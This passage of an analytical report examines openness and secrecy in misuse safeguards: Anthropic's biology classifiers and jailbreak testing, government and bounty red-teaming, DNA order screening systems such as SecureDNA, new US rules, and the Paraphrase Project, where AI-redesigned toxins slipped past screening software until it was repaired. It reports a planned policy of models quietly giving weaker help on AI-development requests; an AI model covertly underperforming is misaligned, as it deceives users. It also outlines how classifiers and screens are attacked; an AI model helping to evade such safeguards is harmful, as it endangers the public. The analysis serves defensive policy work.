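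Anthropic has said more about false alarms. When the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 flags a question, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that a revision had reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Because this figure is relative, it could mean a fall from 20 switches per 1,000 biology questions to 3, or from 2 to 0.3. To judge whether the revision was wise, a reader would also need to know how many more harmful requests it lets through, if any.

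Companies have a steady commercial reason to loosen their classifiers, because customers mainly push them to do so. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its classifiers' interventions. People notice when a classifier blocks a harmless question, but nobody outside the company is likely to notice a harmful answer that it missed, so outsiders have little evidence with which to object to a looser classifier.

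### Fewer screens for vetted users

Companies can reduce false alarms without loosening the classifier for everyone by exempting people who need to ask alarming questions. A vaccine researcher, for example, may ask daily about things that hardly anyone else has a good reason to know. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access programme that the company developed with the US government. Axios reports that Anthropic also restricts access to its Mythos models because of their advanced cyber and biological abilities. OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity, giving a group of testers Astra's most advanced abilities first, with defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

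Exempting vetted users fits the test results well. If 26 per cent of hard chemistry questions trigger a classifier, a few thousand vetted chemists probably account for a large part of the useful work it blocks. But an exempt account is more valuable to steal than a fact-checker's account with access to a deepfake detector, because it gives the thief dangerous answers directly instead of showing what the detector misses. The company therefore has to keep monitoring exempt users, who may be working on confidential research.

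WITNESS's concern about who gets left out of vetting also applies here, because the laboratory facing an outbreak may be a small one in a country where the company has no office.

Exemptions for vetted users do little to make the classifier more open. These users get a less restricted model, but no right to examine the classifier or publish what it blocks.

### Checking the company's figures

Critics object that outsiders have to trust Anthropic's figures, but anyone with an account can check some of them by asking Claude harmless chemistry questions and counting the refusals. Measuring how often the classifiers miss harmful content is much harder, because a tester needs permission to ask dangerous questions and the expertise to judge the answers. Anthropic also scores each answer against one from an unscreened model, which only the company can supply.

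The company also decides what counts as failure. Anthropic's statements that testers found no universal jailbreak depend on how many questions an attack must answer, and in how much detail, to count as one. Its definitions are reasonable, and it published enough for readers to see that some attacks came fairly close. A less candid company could choose a definition that made almost any system look secure. CDT (2024), a US digital-rights organisation, urged the government's AI safety institute to encourage developers to document how robust their guardrails are.

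A dispute in June 2026, though unrelated to weapons, shows that a private screen can affect people who don't know it is there. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models were to recognise requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Critics were able to object because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its system card. Publishing a screen's rules can therefore make a company answerable even when the weights stay private.

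**Government testers** can overcome more of these obstacles than anyone else outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, explained in an early statement of its approach that its experts try to break models' safeguards. It attacked prototypes of Anthropic's 2025 system and versions of the 2026 one, which its US counterpart, CAISI, also tested. The institute argues that state bodies can draw on national security information that other evaluators lack. This is an advantage in testing a weapons classifier, because a government expert may recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to a computer scientist.

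But the public sees only part of what these testers learn. The industry association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and publish selected results with restrictions on proprietary and security-related information. Government testing can replace publication as a way to find flaws, and it gives ministers an independent view. Everyone else has to trust the institute as well as the company, which is an improvement if the institute is willing to publish unfavourable findings.

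The AI Security Institute has also published guidance that others can use. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduces a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose five principles form a step-by-step plan for such evaluations. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The example connects test results to the decision to deploy, so a developer has to explain why a given number of hours without a successful attack is enough. Such guidance makes companies' claims easier to compare and gaps in them easier to spot, but it cannot be used to verify the numbers they report.

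Bounties are better at finding flaws than at informing the public. Park and Park's model of hackers suggests that they matter because a closed system deters honest investigators more than dishonest ones unless someone pays them. OpenAI offers $50,000, though its vetting and non-disclosure agreement restore some of the barrier. Anthropic's experience shows that a bounty can miss flaws that determined experts find, so a bounty with no winners is only moderately good evidence that a classifier is robust.

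Academic review adds less. The 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers could question its reasoning and statistics, but they could not rerun its tests without the classifiers and the Claude models behind them. Private organisations such as Haize Labs, Gray Swan and FAR.AI have attacked versions of Anthropic's system, so they can judge it from experience. Their work would reassure outsiders more if they could publish their own conclusions once Anthropic had fixed the flaws they found.

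None of these checks provides a classifier to people who run open-weight models. A large developer can follow Anthropic's published method, but the method requires a capable model to write the training data, experts who know which knowledge is dangerous, and testers to attack the classifier. A hospital that runs an open-weight model for its doctors has none of these resources.

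## DNA order screening: open tools and hidden hazard lists

Anthropic and OpenAI can screen questions about biology because people reach their models through the companies' own servers. But universities and research institutes publish the weights of many AI models that design proteins or genomes, without a screen. Most laboratories order their longer DNA from a specialist company, so screening is left to that company.

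One advantage of screening DNA orders is that it covers the output of every design model, as well as sequences that someone copied from a public database without using AI. But the company sees only the sequence and the customer, and does not know what the customer asked a model to design. In 2023, researchers found a weakness in this screening that AI design had exposed, and they fixed it before describing it.

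Some researchers want to build part of the protection into the models. In 2025 Mengdi Wang and colleagues called in *Nature Biotechnology* for built-in safeguards, including watermarks for designed proteins and ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The same year, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, a genome model with open weights. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Rando and colleagues recommended a similar approach for image generators. In both cases, further training could restore some of what is missing. Leaving out the viruses also makes Evo 2 less useful to virologists doing legitimate research.

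In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) suggest connecting the two checks. Most users would reach a design model through a hosted service, which would log designs of controlled sequences so that DNA companies could screen for them. Registered developers could still share the source code. This form of tiered access would require the groups that now publish weights freely to stop.

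### How a company screens an order

DNA companies began screening orders before any government required it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Jason Gammack, whose company makes DNA, describes today's routine in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software checks each order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other risks. If it finds one, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

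Screening software usually compares an order with controlled and uncontrolled sequences and estimates which it more closely resembles. Related organisms share many genes, so a harmless gene from a soil bacterium may look much like one from a dangerous relative. An expert then has to review the order. The price of DNA has dropped more than a thousandfold since 2002, but the expert's fee does not fall with it. If a review costs $50, it adds half a per cent to a $10,000 order and 50 per cent to a $100 one.

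Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers. Baum and colleagues estimate that these members account for about 80 per cent of global DNA synthesis. That figure may be out of date, because the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gave the same one years earlier and the industry has grown much larger since. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the check may win the order from one that doesn't.

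### The Common Mechanism

NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* proposed a shared screening tool. The proposal grew out of a 2018 paper, when most countries did not require companies to screen and each firm in the consortium maintained its own system. NTI gave three main reasons for a shared tool. Screening made up a growing share of companies' costs, which discouraged them from keeping it up to date. A tool available worldwide would let new companies enter the market without developing their own. A regularly updated standard would give governments some assurance about the companies on their territory.

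The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, now runs the Common Mechanism and distributes it as open-source software. A small manufacturer can download it and see why it flagged an order. The software runs on the manufacturer's own computers, so the customer's sequence, which may be a trade secret, doesn't have to be sent to anyone else. Outside scientists can compare it with other tools and correct its mistakes.

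A developer who publishes screening code must still decide what to do with the annotations, which explain what a sequence does and why it is a concern. Reviewers need some of this information to judge a flagged order, but the annotations could be an information hazard if collected in one place. The developer can publish the software and the names of regulated organisms, and give the more detailed annotations only to vetted companies. Publishing the names reveals little, since governments already publish lists of controlled pathogens.

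Openness is harder to maintain when a hazard is new. The founders of the rival project SecureDNA objected in *Securing Global Biotechnology*, an early description of the project, that a public database cannot block a newly discovered threat without also telling potential adversaries about it. They wanted a system that could add the threat without disclosing it.

### SecureDNA, step by step

A foundation in Basel runs SecureDNA and offers it free to DNA companies. The customer software is open source, but the list of sequences it screens for is secret. Baum and colleagues, several of whom work at the foundation, explain that knowing which segments the system defends "would enable evasion". Screening is difficult because the system has to check each order against the list without revealing the order to the foundation or the list to the customer.

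The first task is to build the list.

1. Scientists and regulators choose the controlled sequences, and software cuts them into short overlapping pieces. Call this set *β*.
2. For some pieces, chosen at random, the software predicts variants that would probably still work. These form a second set, *β′*.
3. The software removes every piece that also occurs in a known harmless sequence. Call the harmless set *α*.

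The remaining pieces form the protected set, (*β* ∪ *β′*) ∖ *α*. Similarly, a publisher that wanted to recognise passages from a banned book could list the book's phrases and close rewordings, then delete phrases such as "on the other hand" that appear in thousands of other books. Any phrase still on the list would indicate the banned book alone. SecureDNA likewise looks for exact matches to pieces that no known harmless organism contains, so no expert has to decide which of two organisms an order resembles more.

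The comparison relies on hashing. A hash function turns an input into a string of characters that is always the same for that input and is hard to reverse. If the company and the database both hashed their pieces, they could compare the results without exchanging any DNA sequences. This alone would not be safe because the pieces are short, so either side could hash a huge number of possible pieces and look for matches, as someone might find a four-digit code by trying every combination. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key to the hash, which a separate key server applies without giving the key to either side.

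The order must also stay hidden from the key server, so the company disguises each piece first. Suppose a piece corresponds to the number 5. The company multiplies it by a random number, 7, and sends 35. The server multiplies by its key, 11, and returns 385. The company divides by 7 and gets 55, which is 5 × 11, without ever having sent the server the 5. With ordinary multiplication, the company could work out the key by dividing 55 by 5. The real system uses operations on elliptic curves, where nobody knows a practical way to work out the key.

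A single key server would be a tempting target, since anyone who stole the key could start testing guesses about the list. Its failure would also halt DNA production everywhere. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among five servers, any three of which can do the work. It uses a method that Adi Shamir, one of the paper's authors, published in 1979. The key is the value at zero of a curve such as

f(x) = 11 + 2x + 3x²

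and each server holds one other point on it. The first three hold f(1) = 16, f(2) = 27 and f(3) = 44. Three points fix the curve, and here the key is 3 × 16 − 3 × 27 + 44 = 11. Two points are compatible with every possible key. In SecureDNA the servers never put the key back together, even to use it. Each applies its own share, and the company combines the answers. The servers also replace their shares every week or two, so a thief would need to break into three of them between changes.

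If each server had an independent 5 per cent chance of a break-in during that time, the chance of losing three or more would be about 0.1 per cent. Assuming independence is optimistic when all five run similar software. The paper's design places the servers in several geographical zones, which helps more against power cuts and local seizures than against a flaw in the code.

The key servers also limit how many pieces a company can hash in a given time, based on how fast it could plausibly make DNA. Without a limit, a company could reconstruct the list by repeated guessing. Query limits work better here than for deepfake detectors because a company's production capacity provides a basis for setting them, while there is no similar basis for estimating how many videos an honest journalist needs to check.

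Finally, the company sends the hashed pieces to the database, which compares them with its hashed list and returns the order as accepted, flagged with an alert or denied. If nothing matches, the database's operator learns little more than the length of the order. The company also receives a signed and dated certificate that it screened a given number of pieces against a particular version of the list. It can show this to a regulator, or to a court if someone later misuses DNA that it sold.

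Some laboratories have permission to work with dangerous organisms, so they can get exemptions for orders that would otherwise be denied. A vaccine researcher can ask her institution's biosafety officer for an exemption token, a digital certificate that lists the sequences she may have. She proves her identity with a physical security key costing $20 to $30, and the system notifies the officer, the head of the laboratory and the institution's lawyers when she uses the exemption. AI companies exempt vetted users from some classifiers for the same reason, but the token is narrower because it covers only the listed sequences.

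### The trial on 67 million nucleotides

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on past orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The sample contained more than 150,000 genes and shorter fragments, totaling 67 million nucleotides (the letters of DNA). About 61 million of these nucleotides were for biological research, and the rest were for storing data in DNA.

| Result | Share of sequences |
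|---|---|
| No match of any kind | 96% |
| Denial recommended | 0.272% |
| Of which: controlled or potential pandemic viruses | 0.207% |
| Of which: toxins, or genes that make a milder microbe more dangerous | 0.046% |
| Of which: false alarms | 0.019% |

The false alarms were 30 fragments from relatives of controlled viruses, which nobody had deposited in GenBank, the main public collection of DNA sequences. The system would have denied about 400 sequences, so roughly 93 per cent of its denials were correct. This is far better than the text detectors achieved in a school, even though controlled sequences are much rarer among DNA orders than machine-written essays are among schoolwork. "Correct" here means only that the sequence was controlled, and the customers may all have had permission to order them.

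Baum and colleagues stress that no sequence already in GenBank caused a false alarm, but this is largely because the software had removed harmless GenBank sequences from the list beforehand. The 30 unfamiliar fragments are a better test. From their false-alarm rate, Baum and colleagues estimate that the system would wrongly deny about four sequences a day worldwide. SecureDNA's founders had predicted about one false alarm in all of 2030, but they had considered only chance matches and apparently not the many harmless viruses that nobody has sequenced yet.

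Baum and colleagues also report that SecureDNA missed none of the controlled sequences in the sample, but this is weaker evidence. If there were about 380 of them, as the correct denials suggest, a system that misses up to 0.8 per cent of controlled sequences could still miss none of them by luck. The paper describes manual checks of flagged sequences, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. A sample of ordinary orders also cannot show how the system would perform against a customer trying to deceive it.

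Outsiders cannot easily repeat the trial because the orders are confidential under legal agreements with the companies. Baum and colleagues advise interested researchers to approach the companies and offer to sign non-disclosure agreements. An independent team could instead run a new test if the foundation allowed enough queries.

### What the secrecy costs

Outsiders can read SecureDNA's code but not its hazard list. Baum and colleagues do name the categories that the system covers by default, including pathogens under national and international export controls, viruses that the scientific literature describes as potentially pandemic, and other viruses that spread between people and could be misused. Critics can therefore argue about which organisms belong on the list, but they cannot check whether the foundation has chosen good sequence fragments to screen for or predicted the right variants.

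If SecureDNA's list wrongly includes a common laboratory sequence, customers will complain and expose the mistake. For hazards that are already public, the DNA manufacturer can also see which known sequence the order matched. Nobody complains when the list omits a hazard, because the manufacturer just makes the DNA. A scientist in another country might notice such a gap in an open database. To find its omissions, SecureDNA has to rely on its own experts, on companies and governments that contribute sequences, and on people with permission to test it with controlled sequences.

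Early on, SecureDNA's founders strongly recommended publishing the code and paying many prizes for exploits before trusting the system with sensitive data. Park and Park think closed systems need this kind of paid, authorised attack. It is a partial answer, because it would find faults in the cryptography and the software more readily than gaps in the biology, which an attacker could demonstrate only with hazardous sequences.

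The design also partly follows Kerckhoffs's rule, since the method is public and the key is short, secret and frequently replaced. Changing the key would not help once someone had read the list itself. But unlike the owner of a leaked classifier, the foundation could draw a new random selection of pieces and variants from the same hazards, which would make part of what the thief had learned out of date.

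Users must still trust the operator to some extent. SecureDNA replies that they need to trust no single person or server, since three key servers must cooperate and the database holds only hashes. The foundation is a non-profit in a neutral country, and the authors include cryptographers and biologists from the United States, China, Denmark and Israel. These measures protect well against theft and spying but do less to ensure that the list is right. A design in which no single party needs to know the whole list can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for its contents. Similarly, the signed certificate can prove that a company screened against version 40 of the list, for example, but not that version 40 was right.

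A secret list could also be used to block orders for bad reasons. Under the founders' plan, a minimum number of authorised experts could add a hazard without telling anyone else, and Baum and colleagues suggest that countries might one day screen for emerging threats that they do not publicly acknowledge. Officials could use this power to hinder a foreign competitor's drug research. The founders thought that certificates for legitimate laboratories would prevent such abuse, but these would help only if the laboratory's own authorities were willing to sign them, and a customer told only that its order was denied might not know what to ask them for. Companies that screen orders can at least choose which set of sequences to screen for, so one that distrusted the default list could use another.

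Cost and worldwide adoption, NTI's original reasons for a common tool, do not favor either system. Both are free, and Baum and colleagues estimate that SecureDNA's servers cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year to run. The open tool offers more independence and scrutiny, while SecureDNA can screen for unannounced hazards. That ability may matter little now, because Baum and colleagues say that no credible and accessible pandemic virus is publicly known, but if someone identified one, a hidden entry on the hazard list would be much safer than a public one.

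A manufacturer can check each order for known hazards with an open tool on its own machines, and send disguised pieces of it to SecureDNA to check for the others. The two systems' false alarms would add up, as they do when an aggregator queries several detectors, and most would probably come from the open tool.

### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on DNA synthesis screening. It replaced a 2024 framework that was also a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the changes. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders with software that the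 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screen has authorised.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or companies.

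*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report, collects experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt, who co-authored SecureDNA, hopes companies will now screen every customer, not only those with federal grants. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines.

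NIST will maintain the official list of sequences of concern and the method for deciding what belongs on it, and will test the screens by trying to defeat them. NTI's summary of the requirements includes no rule that NIST must publish the list or the test sequences, or keep them secret. The case for publishing the list is stronger, because the names of regulated organisms are already public and companies everywhere could adopt a published standard. Published test sequences would soon lose their value, because developers could adjust their software to pass that particular test, as Goodhart's law predicts. NIST could keep the sequences private and publish how well each screen did overall. This would give SecureDNA the outside check that its secrecy otherwise prevents.

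Publishing results for individual suppliers is more delicate. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list "strategic ambiguity" among the goals that the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes to achieve by 2030. This means that policies and disclosures should not let a malicious buyer easily identify the weakest companies. The federal policy makes this difficult, because funded researchers must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and anyone else probably can too. Ambiguity would matter much less if every supplier had to screen.

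Congress has not yet required DNA companies to screen orders and customers. S. 3741, a Senate bill introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make them do both, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A similar bill is before the House. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The law would place little burden on their own companies, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, also signed.

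California has gone further than Congress. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), the state enacted a law on gene synthesis companies and equipment makers on 30 September 2026, the day Governor Newsom signed the changes to its AI detection rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) analysed a version in June that tied equipment makers' duties to the 2024 federal framework, which no longer exists. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), a later summary, refers more broadly to a framework based on federal law, regulations or guidance, which would let California's requirements change with federal ones. The summary mentions no duty to publish hazard lists or test sets.

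The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks DNA companies to screen orders and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would make screening compulsory for companies selling in the EU if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread screening abroad sooner than diplomacy does, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. If so, NIST's decisions about what to publish will affect manufacturers and their customers outside the United States.

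## The Paraphrase Project: repairing DNA screening before publishing its weakness

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for a workshop on AI and biosecurity at the University of Washington. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist with a background in protein engineering, whether publicly available AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that DNA companies would not recognise an order for it. Wittmann produced thousands of redesigned versions of a well-known toxin. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known hazards, and it missed nearly all of these versions. The two men and their partners spent ten months confidentially repairing the weakness, then more than a year deciding how much to publish. Tessa Alexanian, who joined the work from IBBIS, the non-profit that runs the Common Mechanism, thinks the project was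 the first detailed disclosure and repair of this kind in biology.

### Ten months of confidential work

The Paraphrase Project's website dates the first technical report to 27 October 2023. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz and Wittmann took their designs to the leaders of two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and asked them to test their companies' screening. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, ran 10,000 of the redesigned sequences through it. He told The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, that they passed "like a hot knife through butter" (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

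A White House biosecurity official, Greg McKelvey, read the paper at the workshop and told Horvitz he probably did not want to distribute it. Horvitz recalls a White House official calling the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computing, a zero day is a flaw that defenders have had no time to repair because they don't yet know about it. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the group organised itself like the emergency response teams that handle serious software flaws.

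The group then had to decide whom to tell. It reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Shevlane and Dafoe would call this counterfactual possession. The design tools were public, so secrecy could not stop an expert who thought of trying the experiment. It could only keep other people from getting the idea or ready-made results.

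Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. This showed only that the software could be changed to recognise versions of one toxin, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins, mostly under export controls, and ten were viral proteins. Heise's *Study*, a German news report, puts the number of redesigned variants at more than 75,000. Microsoft's scientists acted as the attackers, and four makers of screening tools adjusted their software in response.

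In about July 2024, the team told the more than 40 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium what it had found and where to get the updated software. James Diggans, a vice-president at Twist who chairs the consortium, said the members were comforted to hear of the problem and a ready solution together. CERT/CC's warning about notices without a remedy also supports waiting for a fix. A company that learned of the weakness in 2023 could have done little about it, and telling more companies would have increased the risk of a leak.

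### Detection before and after the repair

Before the repair, the tools' performance varied widely, and some flagged barely any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Afterwards the tools caught 97 per cent of those variants on average, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint that Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues released in December 2024.

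That average could hide a weak tool. If three tools caught 99 per cent of variants and a fourth caught 91 per cent, the average would also be 97 per cent, but a manufacturer that relied on the fourth would miss nine variants in a hundred rather than the average of three.

The figure also depends on computer predictions of which variants would still work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. The 3 per cent that the tools missed might all be harmless, or might include some of the few toxic ones. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, called this an important limitation, which the paper acknowledges. Making a useful quantity of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and many of the designs may be impractical. He still wanted society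 to act before AI makes that work easier. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought the finding was something to be aware of but "not to be alarmed about".

### Reviewers who could not agree

Wittmann says the team expanded its first paper within two months, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what it should include. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Alexanian heard from some people that nobody should ever share such information because a catastrophe could follow, and from others that nobody could build defences without it.

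At a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Diggans described the review of the draft that became the preprint. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their personal tolerance of risk. The most risk-averse tended to have an outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

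Such a process gives each reviewer a veto, so consulting more people makes a paper vaguer even if none of them is especially cautious. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a detail, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will object and the detail will be removed. With three reviewers, the chance is 27 per cent. An author who consults widely to be responsible may therefore withhold details that nearly everyone consulted would have published.

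Diggans called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. His workshop slides, *DNA synthesis screening*, suggest classifying facts by how hard they are to find: with a trivial web search, with an hour of searching, by reading three published papers, or only by asking deep experts. A reviewer who wanted a sentence removed would have to choose one of these levels, and other reviewers could check the choice. This would settle some arguments, but not those about how much damage a fact could do. Diggans told the workshop that nobody can make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to see whether they are excellent weapons, so reviewers can only offer opinions on that question.

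Nick Sofroniew, another speaker, had found agreement easier to reach. His company, EvolutionaryScale, asked outside experts to review a protein model before its release and told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. He thought this might explain their agreement. The instruction is easy to copy, but the cases differ. His reviewers were judging a model from which the company had removed millions of viral sequences, while Diggans's were judging an account of a weakness in DNA screening.

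Official policy gave the team little guidance. The National Academies note that rules on dangerous biological research have mostly dealt with physical laboratories, but the team worked entirely on computers. Five years before the project began, Lewis, Millett and colleagues had argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that existing security approaches in biology were poorly suited to hazardous information.

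The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz says the reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld. The reviewers had a good case, because without enough detail other scientists could not check the 97 per cent figure or test a new screening tool in the same way.

People may also not believe a vague warning. In January 2025 Alexanian spoke to scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible biological design. Many papers they had read on AI and biosecurity contained hardly any data, and they found this one more convincing because it included data. The version in *Science* restored a good deal that the preprint had left out.

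### The IBBIS access scheme

The team responded to the reviewers by publishing the paper openly and letting IBBIS decide who could have the rest of the material. For each kind of material, the team asked what harm it feared and whether publication would make that harm easier to cause for someone who already had the public design tools. It then sorted the remaining material into three tiers. The concerns in the table are those Alexanian described on the podcast.

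| Material | What a defender could do with it | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned protein sequences | Test screening software against them | Might save an attacker some work |
| The same sequences, with each tool's verdict | Compare tools and study their errors | Might save an attacker considerably more |
| Software used in the study | Reproduce the results and build better screens | Would hand over the whole process ready-made |

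Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the scheme works. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving her identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, she signs a usage agreement suited to the material, with non-disclosure terms.

Alexanian says the scheme starts from the assumption that most applicants should get access, and sets out what would exclude someone. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why. IBBIS gives those it refuses its reasons and invites them to reply. This partly answers WITNESS's objection to vetting for deepfake detectors, although a scientist at a little-known university still has to explain more than one at MIT. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science* who helped plan the National Academies workshop, suggested there that scientists with fewer resources should have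 a say in designing access controls.

The scheme also has to outlast the people who set it up. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS has to stop. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely, modelled on a Stanford study of AI that is funded for as long as the university exists. These provisions are unusually thorough. By contrast, a scientist who promises data "on request" may change jobs or stop answering email, and TrueMedia's deepfake detection service closed within a year of opening.

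The scheme's weak point is its lack of independence from the study. IBBIS employs Alexanian, a co-author of the paper, and the company whose scientists led the study funds the scheme. Anyone who thinks the detection figures are too generous has to ask IBBIS for the data and accept its non-disclosure terms. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would turn a critic away, and the published reasons for refusal would make that awkward. An agreement that expressly protected the right to publish critical findings, after a check for hazardous details, would remove most of the worry.

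*Science* accepted these arrangements and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Controlled-access repositories for scientific data already existed, but Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard before. This matters to authors because, if a journal insisted on full publication, they would have to either release hazardous material or not publish there.

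### The 2026 follow-up

In July 2026 most of the same team published a harder test of the four repaired tools, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The test used about 5,500 dangerous sequences, nearly all redesigned, and about 1,000 harmless ones for comparison. Two tools performed well without further changes and exceeded the standard in the 2024 US screening framework. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but upgraded versions of both did better.

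The paper scores each tool with Matthews's correlation coefficient, which takes account of misses and false alarms together:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly. FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0. In a demanding part of the test, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that labelled about 90 per cent of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that labelled about 75 per cent of each correctly would score 0.5. The test had about five dangerous sequences for every harmless one, so these percentages are only a guide, but the gap between the tools is large.

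Wittmann and colleagues conclude that screening would probably flag an order from even a determined adversary who used today's common design tools. They also cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggests that those tools may not be able to produce a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. Such a study is the closest anyone can safely come to a real test, though a harmless protein may behave differently from a toxin.

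The result is a little less reassuring than it looks because the team kept only redesigned variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the original study. That makes sense for testing whether the tools still recognise those variants under harder conditions, but it leaves out the variants that two or more tools had already missed.

The warning for the future is that existing screening tools "will be rendered ineffective" if developers produce design models that can make working proteins with hardly any resemblance to natural ones. Current models appear largely unable to do this. The alternative is to predict what a sequence does, whatever it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible and proposes starting with toxins, because they are the easiest hazards to recognise by function. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such tool is ready for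 use on real orders.

The follow-up withholds its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directs readers to IBBIS. It also identifies the four tools by number rather than by name. This prevents a malicious buyer from learning which software is weakest, but also prevents a small manufacturer from learning which to choose. Sentinel Bio's "strategic ambiguity" has the same drawback. The US policy of having NIST verify screening software may help such a manufacturer more than the paper can.

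### Conditions that may be missing elsewhere

The project had advantages that the owner of another kind of screen may lack. Four tool makers could produce the repair, and one industry body could tell most large manufacturers about it. Horvitz, as a senior executive at Microsoft, could reach their chief executives directly. The developer of an open-weight safety classifier, by contrast, may not know whom to tell about a gap.

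A repair also existed, and the first version came quickly. Speed matters because an adversary might discover the screening weakness independently before defenders repair it. If that discovery took 1.05 years on average, the baseline wait in Commey's model, defenders who needed two weeks on average for the repair would have a 96 per cent chance of finishing first. If they needed ten months, the chance would fall to 56 per cent. The Paraphrase Project falls between these two cases, because the patch for the first toxin took a week or two and the wider repair took most of a year.

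The long delay after July 2024 is harder to justify on these grounds. Once manufacturers had the updated software, secrecy served mainly to protect those that had not installed it and to hide what the repaired tools still missed. Microsoft says companies adopted the patches globally, but better screening software does not help a manufacturer that does not screen its orders. Both concerns are real, but another year of silence would not have resolved them, and in the meantime outside scientists had only the vaguer preprint to work from. Wittmann and Alexanian hope the next team will be faster now that it has an example to follow.

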